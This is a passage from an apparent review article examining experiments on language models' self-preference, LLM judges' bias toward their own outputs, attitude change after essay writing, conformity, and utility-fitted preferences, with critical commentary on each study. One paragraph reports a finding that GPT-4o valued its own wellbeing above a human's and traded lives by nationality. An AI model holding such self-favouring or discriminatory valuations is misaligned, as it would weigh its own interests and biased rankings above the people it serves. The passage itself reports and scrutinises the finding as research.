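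The results reversed with the remaining wording, which said only "You are not Gemini Flash or any other model trained by Google", or the equivalent for ChatGPT. GPT-4o favoured GPT in 50% of pairings when the prompt denied that it was ChatGPT and in 38% when the prompt denied that it was Gemini. Gemini favoured its own name in 87% of pairings when the prompt denied that it was Gemini and in 71% when the prompt denied that it was ChatGPT. In both cases, mentioning a name increased the model's preference for it, even though the prompt denied that the name was the model's own. Lehr and colleagues accept that priming may contribute but consider identity the stronger influence.

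The experiments did not include a control in which the prompt gives a name a prominent role without attaching it to the model, for example by saying that the user works on a product called Kingo. If the model still assigned the good words to Kingo, it would be favouring whatever the prompt makes important, and its own identity would be only one example.

### Role-play

A model may also favour its assigned identity because it is playing the part that the prompt gives it. To test this, Lehr and colleagues kept the identity line and added an instruction to be "neutral and unbiased", reasoning that a model playing a part would then play an unbiased one. The instruction lowered GPT-4o's preference for GPT only from 94% to 84% when the model was told it was ChatGPT, and Gemini's preference for itself stayed at 99%.

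The instruction leaves the assigned role in place, a difficulty with this test that Lehr and colleagues do not address. The prompt still begins "You are ChatGPT", and a model can play a ChatGPT that thinks of itself as neutral. The task also makes neutrality hard to express, because the model must write a name after every word and is told "Please do not answer randomly", which seems to rule out an arbitrary even split.

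GPT-4o almost never refused the original task, but it refused 91 of 480 queries when told to be neutral and 65 of 480 when told to be "neutral and unbiased". Refusing was the clearest neutral response available. The averages exclude refusals, so the reported preference leaves out the answers the instruction affected most.

A bias that survives such an instruction is not necessarily a bias towards oneself. When Bai and colleagues told GPT-4 to treat all groups equally, its stereotype scores also fell only partway, although none of the groups was its own.

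The advice scenarios are a better test because a model can easily give two options the same rating. Lehr and colleagues repeated six of them with the "neutral and unbiased" instruction. Ratings favoured the self-aligned option almost as often as before (64.9%, down from 66.1%). This counts against the idea that models show the preference just to please the user. But these prompts also included the identity line, so the result does not rule out role-play.

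Role-play may be impossible to separate from identity in a model that cannot state its own name, because the model has no identity apart from the role. Reasoning models that can state their names would allow a clearer experiment. A researcher could tell Claude Sonnet 4 that it is Kingo, give it the word test, and separately ask which company really trained it. If it paired the good words with Kingo but still named Anthropic, role-play would be the better explanation.

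### Pronouns

Lehr and colleagues' last argument against role-play as an explanation comes from a test that replaced the two model names with two sets of words, such as "I", "me" and "myself" against "they", "other" and "not me". With no system prompt, GPT-4o's pairings favoured the first set 99.9% of the time, and Gemini's 78%. A version with "we" and "us" against "them" and "others" gave 98% and 81%. Lehr and colleagues conclude that models already associate "me" with "good", and that a system prompt extends the association to a particular name.

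No prompt had assigned a role here, so this is evidence that the association exists before a role is assigned. It does not show that the association is about the model. People may write more positively about themselves than about others, and Lehr and colleagues suggest that the pattern may come from language learned in early training. Hu and colleagues found that web text is more positive after "We are" than after "They are", which supports this suggestion, at least for the plural pronouns. A model trained on such text could learn to pair "we" with "wonderful" without "we" ever referring to the model. "Other" and "not me" also sound colder than "me", regardless of who is speaking.

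Word associations of this kind could also explain the Kingo result. The model would learn from human writing that first-person words go with good things, and because the system prompt links "Kingo" to the speaker, it would associate "Kingo" with good words too. Lehr and colleagues propose nearly the same mechanism but describe it as a foundational preference for "me". The experiments do not show whether the model is evaluating itself or continuing a habit of human writing.

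Psychologists measure implicit self-esteem in people as an association between the self and good things. A model that transfers such an association to any name it is given may have something that plays part of the same role. Lehr and colleagues inferred this from models' answers and did not examine their activations. They state that their results do not imply sentience.

### Models' ratings of their own writing

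Earlier studies tested whether models overrate text they have written. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defines self-preference as a model scoring its own outputs above others' when human annotators consider them equally good. In this study, models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more.

Unlike in the experiments with names, nobody tells the judge who wrote what, so the preference may be for the text and not its author. Lehr and colleagues point out that a model may write in a certain style because it regards that style as good. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *llm evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* offers another explanation. To mark an answer, a judge has to work out its own answer to the question, and two attempts by the same model tend to agree. The judge would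 then tend to favour its own answer without recognising it, as a person would if they unknowingly marked their own exam.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested how much of the effect comes from judges that cannot tell which answer is better. They took questions on which the judge had given the worse of two answers and measured how likely it was to vote for its own. Then they replaced its answer with a third model's answer that was also worse than the alternative. If the judge is merely unsure, it should vote for the third model's answer about as often as for its own.

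On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 35.5%, only 0.3 percentage points higher than for other models' wrong answers. For Qwen2.5 72B, the probability was 62.0% and the difference was 19.3 points. Across all the experiments, with 37,448 evaluation pairs, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

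The preference disappeared when Roytburg and colleagues repeated Panickssery and colleagues' experiments on news summaries. GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior ones, and GPT-3.5 showed a similar gap. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so these figures depend partly on its judgment. Most models in the study date from 2024 or earlier.

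Familiarity is another possible cause. *Play Favorites* (2025) describes evidence that models give higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text that is easy for the model to predict. A model's own writing is usually easy for it to predict. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether judges still favoured their own outputs among the quarter of outputs most predictable to each judge. On a ratio where 1 means no self-preference, the result was 1.48 for coding problems and 1.03 for health questions. Familiarity may therefore explain nearly all of the effect for health questions but much less of it for coding problems. Self-preference was also stronger for outputs that the judge identified as its own.

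Other findings suggest that judges respond to shared characteristics more than to authorship. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which used three other models as a reference for quality, found that changing the style of the responses or the judge's later training data could reduce the bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models that behave like them, which would be hard to describe as a preference for oneself.

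### Labels that say "your own"

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of Lehr and colleagues' idea on newer models. The ten models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To remove writing style as a factor, they gave each model the same 200 one-sentence story elements and asked it to choose the 20 most useful for a single story. The models then rated one another's selections on a seven-point scale. A simple classifier could identify which model made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, so each model still had recognisable habits.

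When selections were unlabelled, GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 points higher than others', while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower. These gaps mostly reflected quality, because other judges also rated the strongest models' selections highly. Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points after adjusting for quality and each judge's strictness, and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

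They then labelled selections as either "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised ratings by 0.43 points relative to the "other" label, and the selection's true source made no significant difference. All ten models showed this pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its ratings for the "own" label, while GPT-5.5 lowered its ratings for the "other" label. In another experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered feasibility scores.

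This supports the central behavioural finding of Lehr and colleagues in a different task and without naming any product. But the labels differ in more than ownership. Chae and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges rated text lower when it was labelled as written by a language model than when it was labelled as written by a human. "Another language model" may carry the same stigma, while "your own selection" does not mention language models. A third label, such as "a human editor", would help separate the effect of this stigma from that of ownership.

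Naming the model that wrote an answer can instead reduce self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a November study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced this bias by about 8%. Unlike the label "your own selection", a model's name has a reputation. GPT-4o can also favour an answer labelled "GPT-4o" as its own only if it knows that it is GPT-4o, and through the API it often did not know this.

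## Attitude change after writing an essay, and other classic experiments repeated on models

People sometimes change their opinions to fit what they have just done. In the 1950s the psychologist Leon Festinger coined the term "cognitive dissonance" for the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts, and proposed that people relieve it by changing one of them. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o also changes its attitudes to match its behaviour. Lehr and a co-author, Banaji, also ran the self-preference experiments with model names.

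### The induced-compliance experiment

Psychologists usually study this kind of attitude change with a method called induced compliance. They get students to write an essay arguing for a position they oppose, such as higher tuition fees at their own university, and then ask what they think of that position. The researchers tell some students to write the essay and tell others that taking part is voluntary, though nearly all of the second group agree to write it.

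Dissonance theory predicts that students who freely agree to write the essay will change their attitude more than students who have no choice. Students who agreed freely can't excuse the essay by saying they were told to write it, so it conflicts with their opinion. The easiest way to remove the conflict is to decide that higher fees are not so bad.

Daryl Bem's self-perception theory leads to the same prediction but doesn't involve discomfort. Bem proposed that people work out their own attitudes partly by observing their behaviour, much as an outsider would. An outsider learns more about a student's opinions from an essay the student volunteered to write than from one the student had to write.

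### GPT-4o's essays about Vladimir Putin

Lehr and colleagues ran their first study on the ChatGPT website in October 2024. In 150 separate conversations, GPT-4o wrote 50 favourable essays about Putin, 50 hostile ones and 50 control essays about the normal distribution. The researchers told the model it could choose which kind of essay to write but that one kind would be more useful.

The researchers then announced an "unrelated task" and told GPT-4o to base its answers on its broad knowledge of Putin, not on the essay. It rated his overall leadership, impact on Russia, economic effectiveness and vision on seven-point scales. The researchers asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that one rating could not influence the next. In pilot tests, the model's ratings had varied between accounts and from day to day, so the researchers always ran the three kinds of essay on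 the same account and day.

GPT-4o's verbal ratings of Putin sometimes did not match its numerical ratings. For example, it called him a "Slightly to Somewhat Bad" leader, which corresponds to 2.5 on the scale, but gave him 3.5. Lehr and colleagues combined the verbal and numerical ratings into one score, expressed in standard deviations from the overall average. The mean score was 1.04 after a favourable essay, 0.00 after a control essay and −1.03 after a hostile essay.

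The second study, with 900 conversations, tested the effect of choice. In half of them the researchers again told GPT-4o that it could "freely choose" which essay to write, and in the other half they ordered it to write a particular one. They predicted that having a choice would make no difference, because a machine presumably has no sense of itself as an agent. The table shows the mean scores.

| Essay | Ordered to write it | Told it could choose | Difference |
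|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 | +0.395 |
| Control | −0.100 | 0.005 | +0.105 |
| Hostile to Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 | −0.168 |

The prediction was wrong. Choice made the ratings more positive after favourable essays (d = 0.98) and more negative after hostile ones (d = 0.25). The effect after hostile essays was not significant in the numerical ratings alone (p = 0.07).

Most of this imbalance comes from the choice wording itself, which raised ratings of Putin slightly even when the essay was about statistics, as the control row shows. This added to the effect for favourable essays and offset part of the effect for hostile ones. When each shift is measured against the matching control group, choice increased the favourable shift from 0.95 to 1.24 and the hostile shift from 0.81 to 1.09, so the two increases were nearly equal.

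Lehr and colleagues call the effect sizes "enormous" by the standards of research on people, but d is a poor basis for that comparison and the means are more informative. The means after favourable and hostile essays differed by 1.76 when GPT-4o had no choice and by 2.32 when it had one. About three quarters of the difference therefore appeared without choice, and the argument about selfhood depends on the remaining quarter.

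### From choice to a "self"

Lehr and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin on four measures of quality and favourability, in case GPT-4o had written better essays when it had a choice and been more persuaded by them. Adjusting for these ratings barely changed the effect of choice.

Lehr and colleagues argue that choice matters in people because the person has to reconcile an action with "my attitude" or "my belief", and that every major theory of the effect assumes a self as the point of reference. They reason that if choice also matters for GPT-4o, the model must have something that serves the same purpose, which they call "a functional analog of humanlike selfhood". They add that the results do not indicate consciousness or free will, and that the model is probably mimicking human characteristics.

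The weak step in the argument is inferring a self from the model's sensitivity to choice. A model trained on human writing could learn that people who volunteer to praise a politician usually like that politician, and that people who are ordered to may not. A favourable rating would then be a more likely continuation of voluntary praise than of ordered praise. This explanation is close to Bem's theory, except that the model would apply a general rule about authors without needing to treat this author as itself.

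Besides offering a choice, the choice prompt also mentioned both kinds of essay and explained that the researchers already had plenty of one kind, while the other prompt simply demanded an essay. Any of these differences might influence a later rating, and the control group shows that the choice wording had some effect of its own. Statistical adjustment for essay quality cannot remove this problem. A more direct check would place essays that GPT-4o wrote by choice after an order to write, then test whether the ratings depend on the essay or the instruction.

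### The dispute over the context window

Lehr and colleagues had considered a simpler explanation for the first study's results, that a page of praise for Putin might make the model's later statements about him more positive. They call this a "context window effect" and accept that it may explain why ratings shifted even when GPT-4o had no choice. But they argue that it cannot explain the second study's results, because the effect should not depend on whether the model chose the essay.

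Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that the context window is "a fact, not a rival hypothesis". Everything in a conversation, including the words "freely choose", affects a model's output through the context window. Attributing an effect to the context window describes how the model works, while attributing it to an analogue of selfhood explains why this particular text had this particular effect. These are different levels of explanation, so evidence against one kind of context effect is not evidence for a self. Cummins and colleagues point out that trivial changes to a prompt's formatting can also change a model's output dramatically, and nobody attributes those changes to a sense of self.

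The objection is right that the choice effect does not rule out context effects in general. Lehr and colleagues tested the narrower idea that only the essay's positive or negative tone carries over, and the choice result does count against that. But the objection does not rule out a self-like process either. Everything a person does depends on neurons, yet psychologists can still explain some of it by attitudes. A psychological explanation of a model's behavior is useful if it predicts new results that a list of prompt effects would not.

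Cummins and colleagues also ran three new experiments based on the first Putin study. In each, the essay was favourable or hostile, and either the model wrote it or the researchers supplied it in the user's message. They ran one experiment on the chat website and another through the API. In the third, they put the whole exchange in a single block of text and labelled the essay as the model's or the user's. The ratings moved in the direction of the essay in every condition, including when the model had not written the essay.

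An essay by someone else also produces the basic shift, which is good evidence that the shift does not require a model to reconcile its opinion with its own behaviour. But the three experiments did not vary whether the writer had a choice, only who the writer was, so they do not contradict the choice effect observed in GPT-4o, although they weaken the case for calling it dissonance.

Cummins and colleagues go further and argue that models do not meaningfully distinguish text they wrote from text a user provided. Other evidence counts against this and shows that models can respond to authorship as part of the context. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025) reports experiments in which a model tended to stick to its first answer when it could see that answer. The tendency disappeared when the researchers told the model that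 the answer came from another language model of similar size. It then changed its mind 33.2% of the time with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, not a significant difference. The label "your own selection" also raised the ratings that models gave in experiments by Chae and colleagues.

In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues reject the charge that they treated the model as human. They say they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance and had stated that the results do not indicate sentience. They also present new data that they say "invalidate" the evidence from the three experiments.

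Researchers could test the main disagreement directly by supplying an essay in the user's message and saying either that the user chose to write it or that someone ordered the user to. If GPT-4o's ratings of Putin moved further after the freely chosen essay, the model would be treating choice as a sign of sincerity in any author. If choice mattered only for essays attributed to the model, the case for a self-like process would be much stronger.

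No group appears to have repeated the essay experiment on a model newer than GPT-4o. Research on a different bias gives some reason to expect a smaller effect in newer models. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, people, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 all gave higher ratings of guilt when incriminating evidence came last than when it came first, but the effect was substantially smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o.

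### Does choice matter in people?

The comparison with people depends on people showing the choice effect, but the largest test of it found none. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 students through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based the design on a 1983 experiment that had only ten people in each group and found a very large effect (d = 2.40).

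At nearly all the laboratories, two groups of students wrote arguments for raising tuition fees. The experimenter told the high-choice group that taking part was "completely up to you", and these students agreed aloud and signed a form. The low-choice group was told to begin. A third group, also given a choice, suggested topics for future university committees, a task that did not conflict with their opinions.

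Students in the high-choice group felt freer to decline, averaging 6.50 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.44 in the low-choice group. But the two groups' attitudes to the fee rise were almost identical, at 2.60 and 2.66 on another nine-point scale, where higher numbers mean more support. The effect of choice was d = −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04. Two earlier reviews of such experiments found average effects of 0.51 and 0.81, far above this interval.

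Students who argued for higher fees ended up viewing them more favourably than those who wrote about other topics, whether or not they had a choice. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers says this tends to support the core of dissonance theory. However, people may also come to favour a position by thinking of arguments for it, which would not require dissonance.

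Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) reanalysed the same data in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, using how free the students said they had felt instead of their assigned group. They found that the relationship between writing the essay and attitude depended on this feeling of choice. Lehr and colleagues cite the reanalysis for their claim that choice strengthens attitude change in people. The reanalysis is weaker evidence about causes than the main result, because the laboratories randomly assigned students to groups but could not assign their feelings. For example, a student who already had some sympathy for higher fees might have both felt freer to decline and rated the policy more favourably.

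Lehr and colleagues considered it humanlike that GPT-4o's ratings shifted more when it had a choice, but atypical of people that they shifted at all when it had none. In the replication across 39 laboratories, people's attitudes shifted without choice, and having a choice did not increase the shift. GPT-4o's behaviour was therefore closer to the textbook description of dissonance than to that of the nearly 4,000 students in the replication.

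### Experiments that models have read about

A model could reproduce the textbook result because its training data included descriptions of the experiment. Most introductions to psychology describe cognitive dissonance, and Lehr and colleagues used a typical instruction from experiments on people, telling the model that the researcher already had enough essays on one side. Vaidis and colleagues excluded 411 students who had worked out the purpose of their study. Researchers cannot apply the same rule to a model that was probably trained on many accounts of the experiment and its expected result.

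In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (September 2026) examined how such knowledge affects the results of several classic experiments. The best known is Solomon Asch's 1950s study of conformity. Participants had to say which of three lines matched another line, an easy task, after several people secretly working with the experimenter had all given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the group roughly a third of the time.

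Bose gave models a written version of the Asch experiment, in which five scripted participants state a wrong answer before the model responds. In some trials, Bose used the system prompt to tell the model it was taking part in a replication of the experiment, and in others to describe a routine group task. Bose also replaced the lines with strings of invented symbols in some trials, so that the model could not have read about that exact task.

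OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a model with downloadable weights, followed the group only when the prompt named the experiment, doing so in 83.3% of trials with lines and 39.2% of trials with invented symbols. It often stated the correct answer before giving the group's answer, so it had not misjudged the lines. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B followed the group in less than 1% of trials whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

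These figures come from prompts that gave the models no personality. When the prompt named the experiment and described the model as cooperative and keen on group harmony, Llama 3.3 70B followed the group in 46.2% of trials with lines and 3.8% of trials with invented symbols. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 10.0% and 2.2%. Bose notes that a model recalling the famous task would show this kind of drop.

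The effect of naming the experiment varied by bias. The next table compares results for gpt-oss-120B with typical figures for people, all on scales where 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete effect.

| Effect | Familiar task, unnamed | Familiar task, named | Invented content, unnamed | Invented content, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
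| Framing | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Anchoring | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| Sunk cost | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The framing effect is the tendency to prefer a certain outcome over a gamble when the outcomes are described as gains, such as lives saved, but not when the same outcomes are described as losses. As with conformity, gpt-oss-120B showed this effect only when the prompt named the experiment. The effect was larger with an invented scenario than with the famous one, so the model was not just repeating published percentages. It may have learned what a framing experiment is supposed to show and applied that to new material, although Bose used only one scenario of each kind.

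In anchoring, an arbitrary number influences a later estimate. When the model could already answer a question correctly, the number had no effect, but when the question concerned an invented quantity, the model copied the number almost exactly. Bose points out that copying may be reasonable in that case, because the number was the only information available. The model never showed the sunk-cost effect, in which people continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it.

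Bose's results do not establish that the model recognised the experiments. The name "Asch conformity experiment" contains the word "conformity", which a model could take as a hint about what to do. Bose suggests testing this by giving the model the wrong name for an experiment, such as calling a conformity task an anchoring study, but has not yet done so. All the results except those on conformity come from a single model.

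Bose did not test the essay experiment, but the results show that a model can produce a famous human effect on request. A close match with the textbook is therefore weak evidence of a lasting tendency. However, gpt-oss-120B behaved normally when given a famous task that was not named. If GPT-4o was acting out a dissonance experiment, it must have recognised the experiment from its structure or wording. Researchers could test this by keeping the offer of choice but changing the familiar cover story, and by replacing Putin with an invented leader.

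A model trained on descriptions of an effect does not always reproduce it. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 2 play characters in simulations of three classic studies of attitude change. In one, a character called Priya spends half an hour turning pegs on a board and is then offered $5 to tell the next participant that the task was fun. Without further guidance about how to think, the characters did not change their attitudes in any of the experiments.

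Matyas and colleagues then wrote psychological theories into the simulation as a series of steps. In the version based on Festinger's theory, the model summarises the character's situation, lists the character's attitudes and beliefs, and looks for conflicts among them. If it finds an important conflict, it notes that the character feels discomfort, proposes three ways to resolve the conflict and stores the most plausible one in the character's memory. These characters did change their attitudes, as did characters built on Bem's theory and on a third theory, in which only threats to a person's self-image matter.

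The scripted characters provide evidence about the theories, not about Gemma 2's own attitudes, because the researchers supplied the reasoning that produced the change. The researchers also adjusted the simulations by hand until the effects were stable. For example, starting every character in the same café created unwanted conflicts for characters who would not have gone there. But the success of the Bem version suggests that inferring attitudes from behaviour can produce the same pattern as relieving discomfort, so the pattern alone cannot show that dissonance caused it in GPT-4o.

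### Conformity in current models

In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (October 2026), Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested six recent models: GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon from Google. All six conformed, which seems to contradict Bose's finding that models ignore the group when the prompt does not name the experiment. The results probably differ because the tasks did.

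Rajasekaran and Vasileiou asked each model to fill a blank in a sentence 100 times. In a sentence about the destruction of a rainforest despite protests, GPT-6 Luna most often chose "relentless". They then offered each model four words, including its most frequent choice and one alternative. The alternative was either another word the model had often used or a word it had never used, with a meaning close to, somewhat related to or far from that of its most frequent choice. The model chose 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had picked the alternative.

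A single other participant raised the alternative word's share of the model's choices by an average of 22 percentage points when the model already used that word, and ten participants raised it by 49. For words the model didn't already use, ten participants raised the share by 30 points if the word was close in meaning, 24 if it was somewhat related and zero if it was distant. The effect grew with group size up to five participants and then levelled off. Claude Opus 5.5 moved least towards words it already used (33 points with ten participants) and Gemini 3.8 Flash moved most (73 points).

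An obviously wrong line in Asch's task is most like a distant word. In both studies, models followed the group when several answers were acceptable, but they almost never followed it to a clearly wrong answer unless a prompt encouraged them to. Psychologists distinguish informational influence, treating others' answers as evidence, from normative influence, going along with a group to fit in. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou use these terms to label their conditions and do not claim that models feel social pressure.

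Informational influence explains most of the results, because switching is often reasonable when ten other people think a different word fits better and both words make sense. Imitation of Asch's experiment explains them less well. His participants are famous for agreeing with answers they could see were wrong, so a model copying them would also have switched to the distant words.

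## Choices between outcomes and tasks as evidence of preferences

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report when asked, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from people's choices. Someone may say they prefer opera to football but go to a football match every Saturday. Researchers use the same terms for language models but disagree about which choices reveal preferences. Some count a model's answer to a hypothetical dilemma, while others require the model to carry out the task it picks.

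If a model's choices between many pairs of options fit a single ranking, this is evidence that it chooses consistently. It is harder to establish whether the ranking affects the model's other behavior, and whether it belongs to the model or to a character the model is playing.

### From choices to utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The 500 outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers used an algorithm to select the most informative ones. They asked the model which state of the world it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and took the share of answers favoring an outcome as the probability that the model prefers it to the other.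 These are stated preferences, because nothing happened as a result of the answers.

Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a utility model, which gives each outcome a score, called its utility, so that the scores predict the choices. A model's answers can vary between queries, so their utility model, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities with a mean μ and a variance σ². It treats each choice as if the language model drew one utility from each curve and picked the outcome with the higher draw. The probability of choosing A over B is then

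P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ is the normal cumulative probability, meaning the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Suppose A has a mean of 1, B has a mean of 0, and both variances are 1. The difference in means is 1, and dividing it by √2 gives about 0.71. About 76% of a standard bell curve lies below 0.71, so the model should choose A 76% of the time. If both variances were 4, the figure would fall to 64%.

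A program searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices. Only differences between means affect the predicted choices, so adding 10 to every mean wouldn't change the fit. A good fit implies only that the language model chooses as if it calculated utilities.

### The original claims

Mazeika and colleagues argued that larger models have more coherent preferences. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in about a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but for the largest models the probability of a cycle was below 1%. Larger models also gave more decisive answers, and their utilities predicted their choices more accurately.

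Other tests checked whether the utilities were consistent with economic theory. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results. The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a given museum. The largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people over another's if asked outright.

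These exchange rates come from fitting a curve, U = a ln N + b, to the utility of N lives in each country, then finding the numbers of lives with equal utility. With this method, a slight preference can produce a large exchange rate. Suppose a is 0.1 for both countries and b is 0.23 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then has the same utility as ten American lives, because 0.1 × ln 10 is 0.23. But if all variances are 1, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 56% of the time. The rate is high because this hypothetical model barely distinguishes between one life and ten.

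### How well a single ranking fits

Newer models also choose consistently. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026), Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes concerning religions, animal species, countries and government policies. The models included GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and subject.

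A ranking may accurately predict a model's choices without expressing a preference. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models which of two American cities had more people. Three gave answers that fitted a single ranking. That ranking reflects what the models had learned about cities, not what they wanted. Similarly, a model might consistently choose one policy over another because it has learned which one people usually consider better.

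*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) applied a stricter set of tests in July. Twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, chose between investment portfolios by replying with a single letter. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. The table shows the range of scores across the models, where 1 means a model fully satisfied the economic axiom.

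| Axiom | What the model should do | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answer with one of the letters offered | 0.758–1.000 |
| Monotonicity | Prefer a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 |
| Continuity | Respond smoothly to gradual changes in return and risk | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Avoid cycles among three portfolios | 0.857–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Treat two identical portfolios alike | 0.000–0.836 |
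| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third is added | 0.122–0.920 |

The models ranked portfolios sensibly, but irrelevant features of the menu changed how strongly they preferred one to another. Most scored close to zero on reflexivity because they favoured one of two identical portfolios for its position in the list. This is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but the same bias could decide a choice between two portfolios that the model values almost equally. Buchanan and Foster averaged out the effect of position before calculating most of the other scores, so the high transitivity scores apply to the corrected preferences, not to every individual answer.

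After this correction, all twelve models were averse to risk, to different degrees. According to the fitted formulas, Alibaba's Qwen 3 (8B) would prefer a portfolio with a 12% return and a standard deviation of 35% to one with a 6% return and a standard deviation of 10%, while Mistral's Ministral 3 (8B) would prefer the safer portfolio. Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to adopt two attitudes to risk that they had chosen in advance, and its choices closely matched both. A model's stable preference can therefore be one that a developer deliberately trained into it.

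### One ranking or several

Utility models usually treat a language model's inconsistencies as random noise around a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model may instead switch between several rankings, each internally consistent. Suppose it uses the ranking A, B, C for a third of its answers, B, C, A for another third, and C, A, B for the rest. It will then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. These combined preferences form a cycle, even though none of the individual rankings contains one. Elections can produce the same result, which is known as Condorcet's voting paradox.

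Chawla and colleagues tested seven models with downloadable weights on 50 items in each of four tasks. Two tasks covered facts about city populations and the half-lives of atoms. In the other two, the models chose the funnier of two jokes and which of two people to sacrifice to a runaway car. Suppose a model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. If its choices come from a single ranking with equal noise for every item, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain in nearly every case. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

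Chawla and colleagues then estimated how many rankings each model used, weighting each ranking by how often it applied. For the car dilemmas, the effective number was 1.00 for Google's Gemma 4 31B, 2.85 for Qwen 3.6 35B and 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.57 for a large set of answers from many people. In most cases, several rankings predicted held-out choices at least as well as a standard single ranking, with the largest gains for half-lives and the car dilemmas.

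However, this is weaker evidence against the utility model of Mazeika and colleagues, in which noise can differ between outcomes. If a language model's evaluation of A varies widely, the model could choose A over B 63% of the time and B over C 99% of the time, but A over C only 75% of the time. These choices break the rule that Chawla and colleagues tested, but they are consistent with a single ranking. Only a cycle in the majority choices, like the one from gpt-oss-20B, contradicts both kinds of single-ranking model.

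Several rankings also don't necessarily reflect several sets of values. OLMo 3 7B had an effective number of 4.86 rankings for city populations, a question with a correct answer. Two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third-largest of the 50 cities, while the most common one placed it 41st. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion". The rankings behind a model's moral choices could include similar confusion, and the choices alone don't show which disagreements between rankings are about values.

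### Choosing while writing a news article or a Reddit post

People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between A and B with no further context. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4, to make such choices both with no task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models could reason at some length before choosing. The study collected more than 1.2 million choices.

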